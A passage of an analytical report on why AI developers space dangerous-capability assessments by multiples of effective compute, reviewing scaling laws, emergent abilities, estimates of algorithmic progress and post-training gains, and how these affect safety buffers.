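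Anthropic did not name the area, and the word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that the tests had an adequate buffer anyway. But its explanation is not specific to one area. If its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, then the buffers in its other evaluations were presumably estimates too, and the 1.5x margin was an unconfirmed design target. Smooth progress is a fair reason not to worry about a model far below the alarm, where an error of 2x changes little, but it is less reassuring for the models the buffer is meant for, which are those near the alarm.

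The same review disclosed another gap that affects the buffer. Some of Anthropic's evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. If these techniques were worth a 2x increase in effective compute, a model that appeared to be at 99 units would really be at 198, with only half of its buffer left. After another 4x increase it would be at 792, about a third above the threshold. Anthropic believed the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low, and it began to track such omissions systematically.

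Anthropic kept the 4x figure in the second version, but as one part of a preliminary check on whether a model needs a full assessment.

### Other developers that used a multiple

Naver, a South Korean internet company, adopted a similar rule. In its framework, as METR quotes it, Naver aims to evaluate its AI systems every quarter for the risk of losing control of them, and promises an earlier assessment "when performance is seen to have increased six times". Both numbers match Google's, but Naver applied the sixfold figure to performance and added that "the amount of computing can serve as an indicator", because larger systems usually perform better.

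Naver's clause is harder to apply than the others. On a test with a maximum of 100 points, a system that scores 20 cannot improve sixfold. Naver could measure computing power instead, but the quoted wording does not mention adjusting for better methods, so Naver could miss a sixfold gain that came partly from them. No one can calculate a safety buffer for Naver either, because a buffer is measured from a capability threshold, and METR found no such thresholds in Naver's framework.

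None of the other frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 appears to use a compute multiple. Nine of the twelve had some commitment on timing, and all of those except Anthropic's and Naver's tied it to events, test scores or dates. Microsoft, for example, runs a preliminary check during the main training run, after it, and before deployment, and repeats it at least every six months. Amazon tests during training, before deploying a new model, and before any major update that could make a model meaningfully more capable.

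By then, OpenAI and Google had dropped their own effective-compute multiples. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and it built evaluations it could run at scale to test more frequently.

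## Why developers chose a multiple of compute

Anthropic spaced its assessments to limit overshoot. Testing once a month could also have done that, and Anthropic did not explain why it used multiples of effective compute instead. Google defined the unit but did not justify choosing it. Readers have to infer most of the reasoning from the definitions, the research that the two companies linked to, and remarks by people who worked on the policies.

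The reconstructed case has five premises, and the companies stated few of them outright.

| Premise | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A model's loss falls predictably as effective compute grows | Google implied it by building the unit from scaling laws, and Anthropic by suggesting loss as the measure |
| Dangerous abilities improve smoothly as the loss falls | Reconstructed. Anthropic relied on smooth progress a year later, when it reviewed its buffers |
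| The same multiple brings about the same gain from any starting point | Reconstructed from the shape of scaling laws |
| A developer knows the multiple before or during training | Anthropic implied it by promising assessments in the middle of a run |
| Most gains in ability come through training | Reconstructed. Anthropic and Google each added a three-month rule for other gains |

### What drafters and advisers wrote

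ARC Evals, which later became METR, gave Anthropic substantial advice on its policy. A week after Anthropic published the policy, the group explained its own view of such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wanted developers to have procedures for catching warning signs promptly, but it did not propose how often to run evaluations, which it counted among the many details the field still had to work out.

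METR also used the word "scaling" more broadly than Anthropic did, to include better plugins, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. Anthropic defined it as increasing a model's capabilities through more training compute or better algorithms, the two components of effective compute. A multiple of effective compute is therefore a natural way to measure scaling as Anthropic defined it, but it misses some of the improvements that Anthropic's advisers at METR included.

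Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped to draft the policy, came closer to giving a reason. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he argued that most potentially dangerous capabilities should be highly correlated, so measuring any one of them should be enough. He added that developers could check the strength of the correlation and change their approach if it proved weak. If he was right, a single number could track a model's progress towards all of these capabilities. However, Hubinger was discussing which capabilities to test, and did not mention the 4x interval.

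In the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*, one reader summarized Anthropic's approach as "run evals, have safety buffer, assume continuity". Another objected that such policies assume scaling between evaluations poses only a trivial risk to humanity's survival, and was not confident that the risk was below 1% for each tenfold increase in compute. The objection applies to any interval, because developers always do some training between assessments. Anthropic would presumably answer by pointing to its safety buffer, which works only if abilities grow fairly steadily between them.

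### How loss falls with compute

Google's definition of effective compute links to an early study of scaling laws, by Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. The researchers, at the Chinese company Baidu, trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, and found the best model for each size. In all four fields the error, ε, fell as a power of the amount of data, m:

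ε = a × m^(−b)

The exponent b lay between 0.07 and 0.35, depending on the task. Better designs lowered a but left b unchanged, so they cut the error by the same proportion at every size. For translation, b was about 0.128, so doubling the data cut the error by 8.5%. A new design that cut the error by 8.5% at every size would be equivalent to doubling the data. This equivalence probably allowed Google to combine better methods, data and compute in one number. It works less well for a change as large as the move from the LSTM to the transformer, where the saving grew with scale.

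Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found a similar law for training compute. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on text from web pages and measured the loss on text that the models had not seen. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the text. With the best choice of model size for each budget, it followed

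L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. A run of 100 petaflop-days should therefore reach a loss of about 2.11, and a run of 400 should reach 1.97.

If a developer multiplies its compute by k, the constant cancels:

L(kC) / L(C) = k^(−0.050)

The proportional cut in loss depends only on k. The next table gives the cut for each developer's interval. Its last column uses the slightly larger exponent of 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues measured when they trained every model with the same batch size (the amount of text processed each time before the weights are adjusted).

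| Interval | Cut in loss, exponent 0.050 | Cut in loss, exponent 0.057 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI) | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| 4x (Anthropic) | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| 6x (Google) | 8.6% | 9.7% |

Halving the loss would take about a millionfold increase in compute at the first exponent.

These figures come from models much smaller than those the safety frameworks cover. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their formulas would contradict each other at around 10⁴ petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and expected the laws to break down by then. They thought this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, but even the top of that range is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The contradiction arose because their recipe added training text slowly as compute grew, and developers have since moved to recipes that use more text. So the laws may have lasted longer than Kaplan and colleagues expected,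 but applying an exponent of 0.05 to a current model is an extrapolation.

Recent work still finds the same general shape. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used standard language models as a baseline for a newer kind, and their loss again followed an approximate power law over the budgets that the researchers tried. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall, because nobody can predict text perfectly:

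L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Multiplying compute by a given factor cuts the gap between the loss and its floor, L∞, by a fixed proportion. The same work treats the law as a local description of the data, since different regimes can have different exponents. A 4x increase in compute may therefore produce a different improvement at 10²⁶ FLOP than it did at 10²² FLOP.

The researchers' careers also help to explain the choice of unit. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2020 paper with Jared Kaplan, and Brown measured algorithmic efficiency with Danny Hernandez the same year. By 2022 all four were at Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive. They had spent years comparing models by how much compute each level of performance required, so a compute multiple would have been a familiar way to describe the difference between two models.

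### Why a ratio and not a fixed amount

Under a power law, a fixed amount of extra compute reduces loss by a smaller percentage as models grow. Suppose a developer assessed its models after every additional 10²⁵ FLOP, with no change in methods. It would carry out 99 assessments in going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP, the first after a 3.4% cut in loss and the last after a cut of about 0.05%. If it instead assessed them after every 4x increase in compute, it would carry out three assessments, each after a 6.7% cut.

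This justifies using a ratio but does not help to choose one. Under a power law, the loss falls as smoothly from 3x to 4x as from 5x to 6x, so no multiple stands out. Developers have to base the number on what an assessment costs, how long it takes and how large a buffer they can maintain. Neither Anthropic's evaluation protocol nor Google's framework includes such a calculation. When Anthropic considered a 2x interval for more dangerous models, it cited their greater risk and did not mention scaling laws.

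An equal cut in loss also does not guarantee an equal gain in ability. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample from Google's research on program synthesis, in which models write short programs to solve a given problem. When Google roughly doubled its model from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters, the share of generated programs that worked rose from 6% to 13%. That share had hardly risen over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

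### Why a small cut in loss can matter

A small cut in loss can matter for dangerous capabilities because the loss is a logarithm, so a small change in it can mean a large change in probability. In the example above, the loss fell by 7%, from 2.11 to 1.97, when compute quadrupled. The typical probability that the model gives to the right next token then rises from about 12% to 14%, a factor of 1.15. Over 100 tokens, this makes the whole passage more than a million times as likely. Much of that gain may concern wording that makes no difference to the task, but a model that has to get every step of a long procedure right benefits from small improvements at each one.

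Part of the loss is also unavoidable, because a writer could often have chosen several different words. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the unavoidable part might be around 1.7 for their kind of text, though they stressed how uncertain the number was. If it is 1.7, the fall from 2.11 to 1.97 cut the avoidable part by about a third, from 0.41 to 0.27. They suggested that the avoidable part was the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it could significantly improve quality.

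The average loss can also hide a large gain in one field, such as coding. Ganguli and colleagues found, though, that lower loss goes with better average results across many tasks. Kaplan and colleagues found that their models' loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, improved roughly in line with their loss on the kind of text used in training. Both findings support the premise that abilities improve as loss falls, when many abilities are considered together.

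### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The interval between assessments depends on specific abilities. In a paper that Anthropic's evaluation protocol links to, Ganguli and colleagues warned that these are unpredictable even though a model's general performance is predictable. Their clearest example is three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the model with 175 billion got 80%. They thought harmful abilities might also appear in large models with no sign of them in smaller ones.

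Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed this reading in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many apparent jumps come from scores that give no credit for a partly correct answer. This could happen in the addition results. If a sum counts as correct only when all three digits are right, and the model gets each digit right independently, then scores of 0.8%, 8% and 80% correspond to digit accuracies of about 20%, 43% and 93%, which is a fairly steady climb. But the choice of score may not explain every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2024, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even under scores that gave partial credit. They also found that models with the same loss did about equally well on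 a task, whatever their size. That finding supports tracking a single quantity, but the sudden improvement on some tasks makes it harder to predict where an ability will appear.

A jump in capability matters for the spacing of assessments only if it can happen entirely between two of them. GPT-3's progress in addition took a 13-fold increase in size. If all the models trained on the same amount of text, compute rose by the same factor, so under a 4x rule a developer that had assessed the 13-billion-parameter model would next have assessed one with 52 billion and seen an intermediate score. Some jumps in the literature look sharper than they were because researchers had few models to compare. In another example from Ganguli and colleagues, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on a broad test of knowledge, where guessing would give 25%. The full model,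 with 280 billion, scored 60%. On the same assumption, a 4x rule would have required two assessments between those sizes.

The safety buffer is more vulnerable because the developer has to set its warning threshold before it has seen scores rise. A developer that looked only at GPT-3 models below 6 billion parameters would have seen scores under 1% and had no trend to extend to 175 billion. Giving partial credit would have shown that digit accuracy was already improving. But success at dangerous tasks is often closer to all-or-nothing. If an attack needs ten steps and the model completes each one 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. A developer that measured the individual steps could anticipate this rise, as long as it had identified the right ones.

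Some abilities also go unnoticed because nobody has tested for them. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that people can give a language model almost any input, so a developer may not know about an ability until someone happens to ask for it. Assessing more often would not reveal an ability that the tests do not cover.

### What a developer knows in advance

Developers can schedule assessments by compute because they largely fix the amount a model will use when they choose the size of the network and the training text. A developer can therefore calculate when an unfinished model will reach four times the compute of the last one assessed, and book its specialists for that day. A schedule based on test scores would give less notice. Companies already planned this way for commercial reasons. According to Ganguli and colleagues, scaling laws turned the development of large models from trial and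 error into something closer to engineering, in which a company can calculate the resources it needs and weigh their cost against the result.

A developer can also forecast a model's loss partway through training. Kaplan and colleagues found that after an unsteady start, the loss follows a predictable curve, and that the early part of this curve roughly predicts the loss after much longer training.

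A developer knows the number of operations for certain but has to estimate the contribution of better methods, normally by comparing smaller models. If the estimate is wrong, the assessment will fall due too early or too late. Abilities can also change abruptly within a single training run. Ganguli and colleagues mention "grokking", in which a model suddenly masters a task during training, and they liken this to the jumps in ability between models of different sizes. Researchers observed grokking on algorithmic tasks, and it may not be common in large language models, but a forecast of the loss would not reveal it.

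### Gains that need little training compute

The premise that most gains come through training was already doubtful in 2023, as Anthropic acknowledged with its 1% allowance for post-training and its three-month rule. As long as post-training gains were modest or arrived steadily, a developer could still use effective compute as the main signal for when to run assessments, with elapsed time as a supplement.

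Reasoning models weakened that arrangement from late 2024, when OpenAI released o1. To train one, a developer takes a model that has finished its main training run and has it make many attempts at problems whose answers software can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. The model learns to reason at length before it answers, and it often does better if it reasons for longer. Some of the improvement therefore comes from training after the main run, and some from compute that the developer or its customers use to run the model.

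In its revised *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI wrote that these advances can unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". OpenAI was explaining why it had changed its rules, and it gave no figures. The statement is still direct evidence against the premise, since OpenAI could see both the compute and the results.

Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP for its main training run and then another 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, which increases its training compute by 1%. If the new version does as well on hacking tasks as a model trained with eight times the compute would have, its effective compute for those tasks has grown eightfold. But the developer learns this only by testing the model, so it could not have scheduled the assessment before training. Effective compute then loses its practical advantage over a test score.

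Developers can restore part of the link between compute and capability by using enough compute for reinforcement learning that it makes up a large share of the total. They would also need a new scaling curve. The scaling laws that the frameworks cite describe how data and compute reduce errors in tasks such as predicting text, and success at long tasks may not rise with reinforcement learning at the same rate. Until a developer has measured that rate over several models, it cannot tell whether a fourfold increase in reinforcement learning is a large step or a small one.

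## Estimating how far a new model is above the last one assessed

A developer that assesses its models at every 4x or 6x increase in effective compute has to estimate how far each new model is above the last one assessed. It knows how many operations it used to train each model, but it has to estimate the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the last assessment. It can do so from the new model's loss, small experiments on each new method, or test scores. Suppose a developer has assessed Model A, has since trained Model B with twice as many operations, and wants to know whether B has passed the 4x threshold.

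### Reading the loss off the old scaling curve

To use the loss, the developer trains several smaller models with A's methods and data and fits a scaling law to their losses. It then measures B's loss on the same test text and works out how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach it. Dividing that amount by A's training compute gives the multiple, K. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, the calculation is

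K = (loss of A / loss of B)^(1/0.05) = (loss of A / loss of B)^20

If A's loss is 2.00 and B's is 1.87, K is 3.8 and no assessment is due. If B's loss is 1.86, K is 4.3 and the developer has to assess B.

Because of the 20th power, a 3% error in B's loss changes the multiple by about 1.8x, so a model at 3.8x could appear to be anywhere from 2.1x to 7.0x. The low end is barely above OpenAI's old interval, and the high end is past Google's. With an exponent of 0.057, the other value that Kaplan and colleagues reported, the same two losses give 3.3x instead of 3.8x. Anthropic's 2023 buffer left a worst-case margin of 1.5x, which is less than the effect of a 3% error. A developer that estimated 4x for a model really at 7.2x could already have used up the whole 6x buffer.

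Subtracting the part of the loss that no model can avoid still leaves estimates of effective compute sensitive to measurement error. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an unavoidable loss of 1.9 and fitted an exponent of 0.093 to the rest. The higher exponent makes K less sensitive to a given percentage error in the avoidable loss, but the avoidable loss is small, so an error in the total loss is a larger share of it. For a model with a total loss of 2.5, a 3% error is 0.075, an eighth of the avoidable 0.6. If the measured loss is too low by that much, the estimate of effective compute is about four times too high. The problem is worse for better models, because their avoidable loss is smaller.

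Errors of this size are easy to make when the two models have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, because the loss is an average per token. Suppose A's tokenizer splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and B's splits it into 900. If both models give the whole passage the same probability, B's loss per token is 11% higher, and B seems to have only about an eighth of A's effective compute. The developer can correct this by dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters instead.

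Other differences are harder to correct. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, list differences in how researchers clean the test text and cut it into overlapping pieces. They also warn that transformers may look better relative to older designs when tested on long passages than on short ones. B's loss also falls if its training text contains more documents like those in the test, even if B is no more capable in general.

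Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, towards the end of a run, and the loss drops as they do. A model halfway through its run therefore tends to look worse than a finished model that used the same compute, and a developer that compared it with a curve of finished models would underestimate the unfinished model.

After reinforcement learning, the loss is a poor guide to capability, because a model can become much better at tasks such as hacking while its loss on ordinary text stays the same or even rises. For a pretrained model with the same tokenizer and similar data, the loss is still a useful guide and takes very little compute to measure.

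### Multiplying the gains of new methods

The developer can instead build up the multiple from its parts. It trains a small model with A's recipe and records how much compute the model needs to reach a chosen loss. Then it changes one thing, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), and trains again. If the new version reaches the same loss with two-thirds of the compute, the change has a gain of 1.5x. The developer does this for each change and multiplies the gains, g₁, g₂ and so on, by the ratio of the two models' training compute:

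K = (training compute of B / training compute of A) × g₁ × g₂ × g₃ …

If B has three new methods with gains of 1.5x, 1.4x and 1.3x, their combined gain is 2.7x. With twice the compute, K is 5.5x. The developer can make this estimate before the main run starts.

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on small transformers. They changed the activation functions, the way the network encodes word order, the normalization of its internal signals, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer. Most changes saved less than a factor of two, and common learning-rate schedules differed very little. Including the move away from the LSTM, the changes gave a combined gain of 7.9x, while multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7x. Measured in doublings, the combined gain is about two-thirds of that product. If B's three methods overlapped to the same degree, they would save a factor of 2.0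 instead of 2.7, and K would be 3.9x instead of 5.5x. The developer can avoid counting this overlap twice by testing all the changes together in one small model.

But tests on a small model cannot show how large a method's gain is at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the new method with C / f(C) operations performs as well as the old one with C. For the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, where the gain grows with scale, they extrapolate a gain of about 77x at the compute typical of 2017. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, they estimate a gain of 352x from the LSTM to an early transformer scaled by Kaplan's recipe.

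The later switch from Kaplan's recipe to equal growth in model size and data shows how small runs can understate an efficiency gain. The two recipes are about equally efficient within the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues tested, so a comparison of small models would have shown almost no gain. Ho and colleagues calculate that the new recipe cut the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time. A developer that adopted it between A and B, and measured its gain only with small runs, would have put B's multiple too low by a factor of 2 to 4.

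Other gains shrink as models get larger. Ho and colleagues expect this of some tokenizers and training settings. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal review by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, cites Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5. He says many innovations that look good in small models do not look good in large ones. A developer that counted such an innovation at its small-scale value would assess too early, which takes extra time but is safer than assessing too late.

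The size of the scale effect is much less certain than its existence. Epoch AI pointed out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, from LSTMs that took less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and that the effect might itself change with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two designs' exponents by 25% in either direction, the exact multipliers changed, but the two switches that depend on scale still accounted for most of the progress they measured. Large developers can estimate the effect more reliably because they have the compute for comparison runs much closer to the size of their real models.

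The measured gain also depends on how carefully researchers tune each version. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a 2025 study found only a very small difference between SGD, an older optimizer, and Adam, the usual choice, for training transformers once SGD had the right settings. Researchers had long believed that SGD was inherently worse. A team that tunes its new method thoroughly but not the old one will overstate the gain.

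Better data is the hardest improvement to measure in this way because the loss depends on the text, so researchers have to compare datasets by test scores. In a 2024 study summarized by Gundlach and colleagues, Li and colleagues claimed a 10x gain for a new dataset, although most older web datasets were within 3x of one another. Epoch AI thinks data may account for most of the recent progress, largely because companies now spend so much on it and have shifted to heavily processed and synthetic text. If so, a developer that multiplied only the gains from network designs and optimizers would leave out the largest factor.

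### Placing test scores on a curve of earlier models

Test scores are the most direct evidence, and they remain informative after reinforcement learning. The developer reads B's multiple off a curve of earlier models' scores plotted against their training compute, as in Anthropic's later definition of effective compute.

A single test covers only a narrow range of ability, so researchers combine many. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale using 1,324 scores. They assumed that

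score = σ(α × (M − D))

where M is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50% on it.

To connect capability with compute, the researchers needed models that differed in size but not in method. They had enough data for three families: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. They fitted M = k × ln F + b, where F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. The multiple between two models is then

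K = exp((M of B − M of A) / k)

The value of k was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, with an average of 0.168. The researchers could not explain why the value for LLaMA 3.1 was so much lower.

This uncertainty is enough to change a decision. On this scale, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.97 and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores 2.22. The newer model is 4.4x above the older one with the average k, 3.5x with k from LLaMA 2, and 8.0x with k from LLaMA 3.1. Depending on k, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is below Anthropic's 4x line, just above it, or above both that line and Google's 6x line. All three figures include the gain from the newer model's ability to reason at length, which Anthropic's rule for pretrained models leaves out.

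Unlike outsiders, a developer can measure k for its own recipe, but it has to train several models to do so and then assume that k stays the same at larger scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same assumption because there was not enough data to test it.

Scores near the top of a test give very little information about compute. For a test with α = 1, the slope the researchers fixed for WinoGrande, their reference test, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 1.3x the compute, while a rise from 95% to 96% corresponds to about 4x, which is Anthropic's whole interval. Errors in the questions can also keep any model from reaching 100%, so a model may stop gaining points while it is still improving. New and very hard tests have the opposite problem, since nearly all models score close to zero.

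Developers' models also have different strengths. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. An overall scale can therefore understate a gain in one field, such as code. A scale for that field alone has fewer data points, so its curve is less certain.

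Testing conditions have to match too. A score can rise because the evaluators wrote a better prompt, used better scaffolding or let the model reason for longer. If A answered at once and B had an hour, the difference between their scores reflects inference compute as well as training. To compare the two fairly, a developer has to retest A under B's conditions.

### Published estimates of algorithmic progress

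A developer may not have finished its own measurements when it has to plan an assessment, and outsiders cannot make them. Both can use published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves each year, but these differ by more than a factor of ten.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who collected the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia text and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They fitted a scaling law in which the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data grow by a constant percentage each year, even if the actual amounts stay the same. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is roughly a threefold gain a year. They tried around 90 versions of the formula, and the ten best gave a similar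 midpoint but a wider interval.

Ho and colleagues' data covers only pretraining, and compute and methods improved at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's review, which draws on work by the same lead author, calls this assumption "clearly false" and reports a criticism by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be much lower. Ho and colleagues warn that their method is not reliable for short periods, and a six-month gap between assessments is a short period.

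*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a faster rate, about 6x a year. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, which with the average k of 0.168 is a gain of exp(0.297 / 0.168). Allowing for the differences between the LLaMA families, the range is 1x to 50x. The estimate is 9x a year when only the models with the best methods for their time are included, whether or not they were the most capable.

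Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in December 2025. It estimates a different quantity, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Scher took an index that averages ten tests, divided it into levels, and at each level tracked the models that set new records for the lowest training compute. The median fall was 16x a year. A weighted average gave 57x, which he rounded to 60x. He chose the weights by judgement, giving more to higher levels of capability and less to weak models, which developers rarely make or test any more.

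The results for single levels were erratic. The compute needed to score 50 fell by about 2x a year, and the compute needed to score 45 by about 30,000x. The second figure is partly due to the order in which companies released their models. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. Scher acknowledged that algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week.

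Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that the result came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with enormous compute. When Scher repeated the calculation without them, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x. Shah accepted that his objection was wrong as stated, but still thought the method overstated progress, since later models are more likely to have trained for the tests and to use more inference compute. He agreed, though, that 3x a year was too low a figure for catching up.

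Catching up is often easier than advancing, because a company that is behind can distil a larger model, while the developer of the most capable model has no better model to distil. The rate of catch-up therefore probably overstates progress when a developer compares its best model with its previous best. It fits better when a developer makes a version of an existing model that takes less compute to train. In Scher's example, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

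Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is at the slow end. In a version of their paper revised in late 2026, they combine the gains they measured or took from other studies and extrapolate to 2023, which gives a gain of 3,360x from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1x a year. Ho and colleagues' rate implies 22,000x over about the same period. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from better data, tokenizers and many small innovations, or from errors in their own exponents.

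The choice of reference model can change the yearly rate as well as the compute multiple. If a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network works on each token, its gain grows by about 63% a year measured against an LSTM but stays at a constant 2x measured against an ordinary transformer. A developer should therefore measure B against A, the last model it assessed, rather than add up yearly rates calculated from a much older baseline.

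Epoch AI's review compares most of these studies and gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2x and 50x. The guess covers post-training as well, and the review describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". In one simple case from the review, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge. Judging by how the scores of OpenAI's other models rose with compute, that implies a lower gain of 2x to 5x a year.

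### What the estimates imply after six months

Suppose the developer trains Model B six months after Model A with twice the training compute, which is close to the historical trend. Model B's effective compute is then 2 × √g times Model A's, where g is the yearly gain in efficiency. If efficiency improves 6x a year, the multiple is 2 × 2.45 = 4.9, which is above Anthropic's threshold and below Google's.

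| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Range | Multiple after six months | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | None given | 2.9x | None given |
| Ho and colleagues | About 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x | 3.5x | 2.7x to 5.0x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 1x to 50x | 4.9x | 2x to 14x |
| Epoch AI | 10x | 2x to 50x | 6.3x | 2.8x to 14x |
| Scher, overall view of catch-up | 20x | 2x to 200x | 8.9x | 2.8x to 28x |

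B passes Anthropic's threshold if efficiency improves by 4x a year or more, and Google's if it improves by 9x a year or more. For each threshold, some central estimates of the yearly improvement are high enough and others are not. All of them put B at more than 2x the effective compute of the last model assessed, so OpenAI's interval would have required an assessment.

The same uncertainty affects the date when effective compute reaches Anthropic's threshold. If efficiency improves 6x a year and compute grows 4x a year, effective compute grows 24x a year and reaches the threshold after a little over five months. With no gain in efficiency, it takes a year, and with a 50x yearly gain, it takes about three months.

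For a rule that covers pretrained models at the frontier, such as Anthropic's, Scher's rate is probably too high because it includes distillation and post-training, and Epoch AI's may be too high because it includes post-training. The rates of 3x and 6x are closer to what the rule measures. For a developer whose compute doubles in six months, they give increases in effective compute of 3.5x and 4.9x, on either side of Anthropic's 4x line. Such a developer therefore cannot use published averages to decide whether it is past the line and has to make its own measurements.

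An estimate also can't assume that capability will keep rising at the same rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, a change that includes the effects of both compute and methods. In tests on simulated data, the paper's method usually detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases where the rate had not changed.

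A developer could allow for the error by acting on the high end of its estimate. If the estimate may be 1.8x too low, the developer has to run an assessment when the estimate reaches 2.2x to be sure the true figure has not passed 4x. It would then run about 75% more assessments. Anthropic did not build such an allowance into its 2025 rule, but it let its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, order a full assessment of a model below the threshold.

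## Post-training gains and assessment by the calendar

Model B's effective compute shows how far the main training run has taken it past Model A, but not how capable it will become, because a model can keep improving after that run with almost no further training compute. Anthropic and Google covered these gains with a calendar-time trigger, which requires a new assessment after a set number of months.

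### How a finished model improves cheaply

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its main training run. Some of these techniques change only the input. In one, a user puts a few solved problems in the prompt with the reasoning written out. The model imitates them and writes out its own steps, which helps because it can use each step to work out the next. The weights stay the same, but running the model takes more compute, since the written reasoning can be ten times as long as a bare answer.

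Tools make up for things a model does badly. Researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other programs, and it then beat the much larger GPT-3 at arithmetic. Agent software runs a model in a loop so that it can split a goal into parts, store notes, test ideas and correct its mistakes. Boiko and colleagues connected several copies of GPT-4 to laboratory hardware. From a single instruction to make a substance such as ibuprofen, the system could search for a procedure, write the robot's code and tell the human handlers what to do.

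Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but needs little text. OpenAI's researchers used 6,209 human demonstrations to teach GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 processed 10 to 25 million tokens in this fine-tuning and 300 billion in its main training run, so the fine-tuning took about 0.01% as much compute. GPT-3 could already read and write, and had to learn only how to use the browser. At that rate, fine-tuning a model that cost $50 million to train, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, would use about $5,000 of compute. Many more people can afford that than can afford to train such a model.

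### Compute-equivalent gain

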